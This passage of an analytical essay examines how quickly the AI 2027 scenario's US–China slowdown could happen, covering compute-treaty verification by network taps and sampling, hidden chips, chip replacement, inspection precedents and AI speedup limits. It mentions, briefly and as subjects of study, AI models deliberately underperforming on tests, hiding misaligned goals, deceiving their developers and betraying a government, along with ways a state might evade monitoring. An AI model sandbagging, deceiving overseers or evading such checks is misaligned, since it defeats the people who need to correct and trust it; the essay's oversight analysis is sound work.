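|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | One design for a secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test, then fitting to existing chips |
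| Scher and Thiergart | Most other methods | Years of research |
| Harack and colleagues | Checking rules on what data centres compute | Impossible today, possible after five years of serious effort |
| AI Futures Project | Monitoring equipment for licensed data centres | One to two years |
| Cankaya | Installing a kit built from parts already on sale | Weeks or months, as a design goal |

The five-year figure comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group centred on Oxford University. The report also gives a looser estimate, that "a few years" of intense work might be enough. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, so a plan that works under them should also work under easier ones. It assumes that a country could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have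 to cover the small ones too. It also assumes that algorithms would improve quickly, making every chip more dangerous, and that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also cover.

Under the paper's plan, engineers would build simple monitoring hardware and install it in the data centres, then set up a separate data centre that both countries had checked thoroughly. This second site would examine samples of each side's work without revealing secrets to the other. The paper predicts that rules for AI weapons will still be hard to check after five years, because no army wants foreigners inspecting its drones.

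The one-to-two-year figure comes from the plan in *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander reported it in Astral Codex Ten and said he had recommended grants to organisations working on the technology. If engineers had begun in earnest when the plan appeared in July 2026, they would finish between the summers of 2027 and 2028. That would be just in time for the scenario's treaty, but there is little sign that the work began on that scale. Naci Cankaya, a MIRI researcher, attended the first workshop on the subject, a two-day meeting of about 40 people in Berkeley. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya described technical demonstrations as still in their infancy and short of people and money. The participants found that a community working on AI treaty verification in China was "essentially nonexistent".

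China's gap in expertise could affect the timetable more than the shortage of money. Neither government will trust monitoring chips made by the other, so China would need its own engineers to build half of the equipment and look for traps in the American half. Those engineers would need months to learn a subject that Americans had been studying for years.

MIRI researchers have also drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The two countries would find the existing chips, move them into monitored sites and track every new one. The researchers believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that better algorithms could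 weaken it.

In AI 2027 that warning would already apply. The run that produced Agent-4 used roughly 40,000 times more computing than the proposed limit, but by 2028 much better algorithms could let a run of 10²⁴ calculations produce something far more capable than a run of that size could have in 2025. Such a run is also easy to hide. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At half that rate in practice, about 800 chips could finish the run in a month.

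A limit on capability, which the two countries might find fairer in December, would be even harder to check. Scher and Thiergart explain that each side would have to confirm that the model it tested was the one the other side actually used. The tests would also have to show what the model could do, and AI companies in 2026 still struggle to detect when a model deliberately underperforms.

### Monitoring the wires instead of the chips

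The most promising shortcut needs no new chips. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes monitoring the cables that carry information in and out of a data centre's machines.

Engineers fit each cable with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through the cable. The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the traffic changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the traffic from the hash. The other country receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the full records.

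Later the inspecting country picks some hashes at random and demands the matching records. The owner can't substitute innocent records, because their hashes would be different. The owner puts the records into a sealed computer room with no outside connection, where machines rerun the work and check that it gives the recorded result. The room releases only the kind of answer both countries agreed on in advance, for example whether the work was training or ordinary use. A more recent version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), extends the taps to every information-carrying wire between the site and the outside world, and is designed so that neither country has to trust a processor made by the other.

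Small random samples are enough because a country that cheats has to avoid detection on every forbidden job. If inspectors check a fraction p of all jobs and a country runs k forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Checking one job in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a country that runs 1,000 forbidden jobs, and a 99% chance if it runs 5,000. Training a large model or running thousands of AI researchers would involve far more jobs than that.

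Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that using taps to monitor the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Much more data moves between the machines inside, so taps there would probably have to be installed in phases.

Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install in weeks or months, using components that suppliers already make. This is still a target, since nobody has built a full version and tested it against attacks in a laboratory. Even after such tests, he doubts that unguarded hardware will soon be able to resist tampering by a powerful government, so inspectors, cameras and sensors would have to watch who enters the building and what they touch. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are more hopeful about sealed boxes, although they also include regular inspections.

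A mismatched hash might mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray, and a government that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the treaty. The two countries would need months of testing to learn what ordinary faults look like. Deterrence may also fail. Cankaya relies on a rule from cryptography that a cheat holds back when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. A president or party leader who believes that the winner of the race will dominate the world may think the gain is worth almost any penalty. The checks would then have to detect cheating early enough for the other country to catch up.

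### Chips that nobody declares

All these methods except spying and lie detection depend on knowing where the chips are. AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the sales records of chip designers and factories. Joint control of the few factories that can make advanced chips would stop new ones from disappearing. Alexander reports that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

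Those figures are encouraging, but smuggling is a reason to be cautious about the first one. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia sold a few million AI chips that year, so the median would be a few percent of its sales. Some smuggled chips end up in large Chinese data centres that inspectors would visit anyway. But their sales records lead to the wrong buyers, and the wide range of estimates suggests that the records have gaps.

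The second figure depends on when the deal starts. In AI 2027, China has a tenth of the world's compute, equivalent to at least 2.5 million H100s. Hiding 1.5% of that would mean hiding about 37,500 chips, which would need roughly 50 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. That cluster would take almost 70 years to repeat the training run that produced Agent-4, but it could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 15 hours.

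The cheating side could also use the hidden chips to run copies of its existing AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors reason that a cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research about 5% as fast. DeepCent-1 has a progress multiplier of 150 in February 2028. By the same rule, 1.5% of DeepCent's chips would support research at about 2.25 times the speed of its human researchers working with all the chips. In a year, the cheating side would make about 27 months of ordinary progress while everyone else made none.

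The reassuring decade doesn't apply to AI 2027, because the deal in AI 2040 starts before AIs have taken over AI research, when hidden chips are far less useful. In a freeze that began in early 2028, a few tens of thousands of hidden chips would matter within a year or two.

### How long it takes to replace the chips

The scenario's treaty involves replacing chips as well as monitoring. We can estimate with simple arithmetic whether factories that start converting in August 2028 could make enough new chips for a "significant minority" by October.

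If the stock of compute starts at 1 and grows g-fold each year, it would be gᵗ after t years, so the factories would have added gᵗ − 1. If the old chips stay in use, the new chips' share of the total is (gᵗ − 1) / gᵗ, or 1 − g⁻ᵗ. If each new chip replaces an old one of equal power, the total stays at 1 and the new chips' share is gᵗ − 1, until it reaches 100%.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The table compares that with growth of 3-fold a year.

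| Months after the first new chips | Old chips stay, g = 3 | Old chips go, g = 3 | Old chips stay, g = 3.3 | Old chips go, g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 24% | 32% | 26% | 35% |
| 6 | 42% | 73% | 45% | 82% |

Around a fifth of all compute after two months can fairly be called a significant minority, so the October claim passes this test. But the two AIs are relying on a supermajority on each side. At the faster rate, the new chips would make up two thirds of compute in about five months if they replaced old ones, and in 11 months if the old ones stayed in use.

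The calculation assumes that every chip leaving the factories on the first day complies with the treaty. A silicon wafer for an advanced chip usually spends three to five months in the factory, and packaging and testing take about six weeks more. Wafers started on 1 August 2028 would therefore become finished chips between mid-December 2028 and mid-February 2029. The new chips would make up a fifth of the total by spring 2029 and reach two thirds between May 2029 and January 2030.

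That doesn't include design time. Engineers normally need two years or more to take an advanced AI chip from first plans to mass production, and the two AIs don't agree to design theirs until July. Even if AIs could finish the design in an afternoon, manufacturing the wafers would take just as long.

The October figure could be right if the factories changed the chips at the last stage. Thousands of wafers would already be in production in August, and engineers could add a separate controller when they packaged the chips or mounted them on circuit boards. They could also fit monitoring boxes to chips already in use. This would need a ready supply of controllers, and it would make the replacement programme more like the retrofit that Cankaya proposes.

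China would probably set the pace, because the two sides convert in step and Chinese factories make fewer advanced chips. If China's compute only doubled each year, the new chips would take about nine months to reach two thirds of its total if they replaced old ones, or 19 months if the old ones stayed in use. The United States would then have to slow its own conversion or let China import compliant chips, which US export controls forbid.

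Replacing the most important chips first, as the scenario suggests, would make these delays less serious. If most frontier research happens in a few dozen data centres, inspectors could start there and accept slow replacement elsewhere.

### How fast inspectors have started

Past agreements give some idea of how soon people could be inside the buildings.

| Agreement | Deal to first checks | Deal to the main result |
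|---|---|---|
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | 17 days | 9 months, when the declared stock had left the country |
| Interim Iran nuclear deal, 2013 | 57 days | The same 57 days, when the pause took effect |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Almost 7 months | About 3½ years, when the last missiles were gone |
| New START, 2010 | About 12 months | Almost 8 years, when both sides had to meet the limits |

The fastest case followed a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013. The United States and Russia agreed on 14 September that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and inspectors arrived on 1 October. Within a month they had confirmed that Syria had disabled its declared production equipment. Ships carried away the last of the declared chemicals in June 2014, while the civil war continued.

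The inspectors moved so quickly because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already had trained staff, laboratories and agreed methods. But they could mainly check what Syria had declared, and the declaration was incomplete. Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017.

The Iran case also depended on inspectors who were already there. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been visiting Iranian nuclear sites for years and confirmed the pause on the day it began.

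The INF Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, was closer to what AI 2027 needs. The United States had to create a new inspection agency for it. The treaty took effect in June 1988, after both countries had ratified it, and inspections began on 1 July. American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and monitored what left it. Inspectors might one day monitor a chip factory in the same way.

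The American inspectors in Votkinsk wanted to X-ray the largest containers leaving the plant, but they didn't have the scanner working until early 1990, more than a year and a half after they arrived, and even then the two sides argued over its use. A system for checking what a million chips are computing would be much more complicated than a scanner.

New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, was slower to begin, although both countries had decades of practice. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in April 2010, it took effect the following February, and inspections started in April 2011. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as Alexander notes, and the treaty expired in 2026.

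No agency exists to inspect AI data centres. A new one could borrow hardware experts from cloud companies and inspectors from the nuclear and chemical agencies. If officials had prepared visas, a list of sites and an inspection manual beforehand, the first teams could probably enter the largest data centres within three to eight weeks of a deal. Without that preparation, the seven months it took under the INF Treaty is a better guide.

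### A freeze first, and a lasting regime later

The two governments could reach an agreement before the better tools are ready. If Washington and Beijing announced matching pauses in January 2028, satellites and power records could show within days whether the largest sites had powered down, and inspectors could be counting idle chips by March. Politicians would have to accept foreign inspectors in buildings that might also hold military work, but they wouldn't have to rely on any new technology.

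Few governments could keep every chip idle for long, because by 2028 hospitals, banks and armies would depend on AI and a total shutdown would do enormous damage. A partial freeze would let some data centres keep answering customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips keep their fast links to each other, but the cables leading out carry only enough data for text. This would slow the training of large models, which requires moving huge updates between groups. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to leave a group.

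Engineers could make this change with small modifications to existing equipment, and inspectors could check it without reading anyone's code. Training methods that need less communication would make it less effective. In AI 2027 it would also leave a serious gap, because the AIs that do the research are already trained. A group of 128 chips could still run copies of Safer-3 or DeepCent-1 working on better algorithms, and those copies would only need to send each other text. A partial freeze would therefore have to shut down the labs' own research clusters completely and allow limited connections only at sites serving the public.

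Network taps could replace the crudest restrictions as they became ready. If engineers had started in mid-2026, that might happen during 2028, at first at a few large sites. If they started only when the treaty was signed in July, the equipment would be ready in mid-2029 at the earliest, by AI 2040's estimate. Sealed boxes or new chips would come later, and converting most of the world's compute would run into 2030.

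The owner of an idle data centre could expel the inspectors and have it running again within days, whereas the missiles banned by the INF Treaty were destroyed. The two countries could get more warning by removing parts that the chips need to work, such as the switches that connect them, and storing those parts in a neutral country. Replacing thousands of specialised parts would probably take a cheating country weeks or months, giving the other government that long to restart its own machines.

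## How far AI labour and early preparation could shorten the steps

The final talks on the Iran nuclear deal took 20 months, the sale of General Motors took 39 days, and a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months. People did nearly all of that work. In AI 2027, superhuman AIs write the code, draft the documents and negotiate. If we accept that premise, these cases could be a poor guide to 2028.

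Kokotajlo and colleagues make this defence most fully for factories. In their scenario, OpenBrain starts converting car plants to make robots in February 2028, and total output is due to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The AIs talk to each worker by video call, explain where every part goes and stay on the phone to every supplier. The precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that AIs would run the conversion about five times faster, which they consider a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences, though they are "very uncertain".

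They also mention Colossus 1, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it took about a tenth of the usual time. They rightly discount his claim heavily. Huang counted only the 19 days from the arrival of the first server racks to the first training run. By xAI's own account the whole project took 122 days, and the company began with an empty factory building.

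The same defence applies to office work, because Safer-3 runs as 400,000 copies that think 75 times faster than a person. They prepare reports in advance on the 100 questions they expect to be asked, and can answer an unexpected question 100 times faster than the best human analysts.

### How much faster a whole process gets

Suppose a process takes a time T₀ when people do everything. AIs can do a share p of it, and they do that share s times faster. The new time is

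T = T₀ × [(1 − p) + p/s]

The work that AIs can't speed up limits how much they can shorten a process, a principle computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AIs can do 70% of the work in a 12-month process 20 times faster, their share takes about 0.4 months. People still need 3.6 months for the other 30%, so the whole process takes about four months, and even infinitely fast AIs couldn't bring it below 3.6.

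| Share of a 12-month process that AIs can do | AIs 5 times faster | AIs 20 times faster | AIs infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.1 months | 8.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 6.3 months | 6 months |
| 70% | 5.3 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |

Making AIs faster would save less time here than giving them more of the work. If AIs do 70% of the work, raising their speed-up from 20 to 70 times would save about nine days. Having them do 80% of the work at the slower speed would save five weeks.

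The formula can also be applied to the guess about factories. To make a whole conversion five times faster, AIs would have to take over work that accounts for 80% of the time if they did it instantly, or 84% if they did it 20 times faster than people. That is conceivable for a car plant. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, had its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942, and didn't reach its target of one an hour until 1944. Much of that time went on redrawing blueprints, making tools and training workers, and AI managers might speed up these tasks.

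A speedup is much less plausible for the chips that the treaty requires, because a wafer spends months going through hundreds of physical steps. Part of that time is spent waiting between machines, and factories already get a few urgent wafers through much faster by moving them to the front of the queue. AIs could choose which wafers to rush, but factories can't give every wafer priority.

The formula assumes that people do their own share of the work at their usual pace. In a July 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo accepted that people's thinking speed limits social change, but expected people with AI assistants to move faster than people alone, at a pace somewhere between human and AI speed. A negotiator who gets a good answer in a minute instead of a week would save time. But AIs can also make the human share take longer, because they produce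 far more for people to read.

### Which steps AIs could speed up

| Action | Work that AIs could do much faster | Work that would take about as long |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to a transparent model | Writing training code, running tests, searching old messages for lies | The committee's vote, interviews with recruits, people reading the results |
| Merging the compute | Drafting leases, adapting software to different chips, checking records | Consent from executives and owners, court hearings, securing buildings |
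| Reaching a verified treaty | Drafting texts, comparing offers, designing monitoring equipment | Leaders' decisions on who gives up what, making chips, inspectors' visits, trusting the adviser |

The law sets some waiting periods, such as the minimum 20 days' notice that shareholders get before voting on a sale. An AI could write the notice in a second, but the 20 days would still have to pass unless the shareholders waived them.

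AI help also arrives too late for much of the plan. In October 2027 OpenBrain suspects its best model of deceiving it, and the model it has in November, Safer-1, is also misaligned. Lawyers could let Safer-1 draft leases, since people can read its reasoning, but few executives would want its advice on giving up their companies. Safer-2, the first model OpenBrain can trust, arrives in January, after the merger and the failed talks with China.

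AI would help most with the treaty, but people would still have to do much of the work. The Iran talks took 20 months. To finish talks of that length in the seven months between December 2027 and July 2028, AIs working 20 times faster than people would have to do 68% of the work. Drafting and analysis probably make up much less of a negotiation than that. If they made up 30%, the talks would last about 14 months and end in early 2029.

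Two superintelligences could bargain much faster if both governments let them do it alone. But each government would then have to trust its AI negotiator, and the smarter the AI, the harder it is to check. In the scenario, almost a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed in April 2028, and AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. The AIs tutor the human researchers, but OpenBrain goes ahead without waiting for them to catch up. Part of the scenario's speed therefore comes from people giving up on checking. This goes badly for the Chinese government, which is betrayed by its negotiator, DeepCent-2.

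Kokotajlo himself now doubts that the technical work could go as fast as it does in the scenario, where OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to an aligned Safer-2 in about two months. When Rodriguez asked him about solving alignment in a few months, he replied, "Most things take more than three months." He thought it would probably take more than a year, and that a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could do it in a few years.

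His reason is that a misaligned AI could understand its situation and hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Researchers would get no quick signal that they had failed, so more AI labour wouldn't let them try, fail and correct themselves any faster. He also expects that a company would have to stop, reassess and perhaps restart training with a different design several times, whereas OpenBrain does this once.

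### What happens when AI speeds up one stage of the work

Software companies have already seen the effects of speeding up only part of a process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. It repeated the analysis on coding tools without AI to check that the method didn't produce false gains.

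Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their finished releases by only 30%. By the formula, a 17-fold speed-up that produces 30% more releases means that writing code was only about a quarter of the work of releasing software.

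Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, output needs both inputs, so even unlimited AI code raises it only up to a ceiling. The gains shrank again after release. New apps became more common in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't rise in any of them.

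The study is a limited guide to 2027. It mostly misses software that companies write for their own use, and it covers tools from 2022 to 2026, which are much weaker than Agent-4. Autonomous agents also can't release software themselves, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, so a company that let them might see larger gains. Demirer told Eastwood that AI tools can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Approving a security clearance or judging what Beijing will accept depends on that kind of knowledge.

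AI does better in research, where it can test its own ideas. In an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. This supports the scenario's claim that AIs could do most of the work on Safer-2, but it is little evidence of how long people would need to believe the results.

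In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On that view, AI should improve faster at code and mathematics than at working out the terms of a treaty.

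### Starting before the alarm

Preparation can shorten the part of a process that AIs can't. If people do a share q of the work before the alarm, the time left after it is

T = T₀ × [(1 − p − q) + p/s]

In the 12-month example, if officials did half of the humans' 30% of the work in advance, the remaining time would fall from about four months to 2.2. Making the AIs faster could not save that much time, however fast they became.

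Scott Alexander gives a similar reason for publishing *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended course. In Astral Codex Ten he cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. OpenBrain's slowdown in AI 2027 lasts about three months, while the one in Plan A lasts more than a decade. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence in Plan A would arrive in 2030 without action by Washington and Beijing, and their deal delays it to 2040.

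Under Plan A, the two countries first move nearly all chips, old and new, to licensed data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and spend years on alignment before going further. Kokotajlo wants the steps to be reversible, so if the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres they had built under it to avoid resuming the race with far more chips than before.

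The deal begins about a year before AIs can take over the coding in AI research. The project's researchers think this timing looks good and that a much earlier start would be even better. They worry far more about a deal that begins when AIs can already do the coding, or later, because a secret project could then use them to speed up its own research. But they expect governments to be readier to act once AI has visibly changed more of the world.

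The slowdown ending starts very late by Plan A's schedule. AIs take over coding in early 2027 in AI 2027, so a deal on that schedule would have begun in early 2026. Instead, serious talks begin in December 2027 and succeed in July 2028, about 16 months after the coding takeover that worries the researchers.

The real timetable may be almost as tight as the scenario's. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AIs would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. They would presumably take over the coding before that, so a deal would have to start by the end of 2027. But Rodriguez asked him about a president deciding in 2028 or 2029, which would already be late if Kokotajlo's estimate is right.

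Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, which at the start needs only one government's consent. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. OpenBrain's slowdown doesn't have this effect, because DeepCent is two months behind and has its own AIs doing the research. Regulating at home first is therefore another step that works better early.

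Kokotajlo also prefers a form of diplomacy that a government could set up before any crisis. During the Second World War, American and Soviet staff officers stayed in constant contact, although their governments had been hostile and Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each country phoning one another constantly, instead of two delegations that sign a treaty and go home. If such a staff existed by December 2027, the diplomats could begin with the hard questions.

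Early preparation also has a drawback, because it warns the side that intends to cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by starting to hide chips a year before the deal, even if the United States carried out its plan competently.

### What governments could build now

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, proposed 23 preparatory measures in 2026 in response to the July letter from AI company employees. The letter, which had more than 1,300 signatures by then, asked the US government to develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research. IFP considers "pace" vague and suggests a narrower meaning. Officials would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving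 customers, safety research or defences against AI misuse. IFP doesn't think a slowdown is justified yet, and says AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

The proposal calls for the testing office CAISI to write the guidelines, including thresholds and a plan for moving researchers and compute. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, staff working inside the laboratories and a direct line to a senior official. Officials and companies would not have to follow the guidelines to the letter, because the main benefit would come from planning together for the "day after" a sudden jump in ability. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government spent part of 18 days arguing about how to judge a jailbreak. A threshold agreed beforehand would have prevented some of that argument.

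IFP counts barely 50 verification specialists worldwide, and it proposes a consortium of government and industry to work on verification. The consortium would arrange for companies to contribute test hardware, coordinate the building of a pilot data centre that outsiders could check, and run a contest. Each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements about how to use it, then could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest could expose weak equipment before two governments had to rely on it.

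IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits on American companies today, without new technology. An agreement with China would currently need large-scale inspections or a shutdown of data centres. IFP therefore wants the US and China to use their new AI dialogue to write shared guidelines and discuss which verification methods each would accept.

Some of this preparation is cheap. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than that every month.

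IFP also wants to extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, mainly through tighter controls on chips and on the machines that make them. OpenBrain could have spent several months on Safer-1 with a lead like that. But China most wants looser chip controls, so tighter ones could give Washington more time to react and also make the treaty harder to reach.

### The laboratories' argument about a limit

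In late November 2026 the companies themselves began to discuss limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability Pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N words is

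exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln Pᵢ]

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a company proposal for laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

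Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection matters for any plan like OpenBrain's. Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, so a company that had reached a perplexity limit could still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies towards models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

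The two companies went from a proposal to published figures in four days, which suggests that laboratories could exchange technical data quickly in an emergency. They haven't agreed on a limit or a measure. If they agreed on a better measure in 2027, negotiators that December could write it into a freeze on capability.

### Which delays preparation removes

| Delay | What people could do beforehand | What would remain |
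|---|---|---|
| Judging a suspect model | Agree on thresholds and put government testers inside laboratories | Deciding whether a model is hiding something |
| Transferring compute | Write standard leases and adapt software to other chips | Consent, lawsuits and customers who need the chips |
| Vetting recruits | Clear a list of outside researchers | The risk that some of them pass on secrets |
| Checking a treaty | Test monitoring equipment and train inspectors | Undeclared chips and distrust of the other side's equipment |
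| Agreeing on terms | Keep officials in contact and draft a text | Deciding who keeps the lead |
| Replacing chips | Finish the designs and stockpile controllers | Months of manufacturing |

Preparation helps most with tasks that nobody opposes but nobody has done yet, and less where people disagree. For example, two governments can draft all of a treaty except its most important number, which may take as long to settle in 2028 as it would have in 2026.

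Consent to a merger is easier to get before companies know which of them will benefit. In 2026 several American companies could still hope to receive the others' chips, so they might accept fair rules for a merger. By November 2027 everyone knows that OpenBrain is in front, and each rival has a reason to hold out for better terms. But an early promise may not last. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause.
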